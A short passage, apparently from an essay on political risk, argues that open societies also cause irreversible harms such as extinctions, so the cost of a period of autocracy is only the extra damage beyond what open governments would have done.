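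Open societies can make irreversible mistakes too, and have already driven many species to extinction. The harm from a period of autocracy is therefore only the damage beyond what open governments would have done in the same years.
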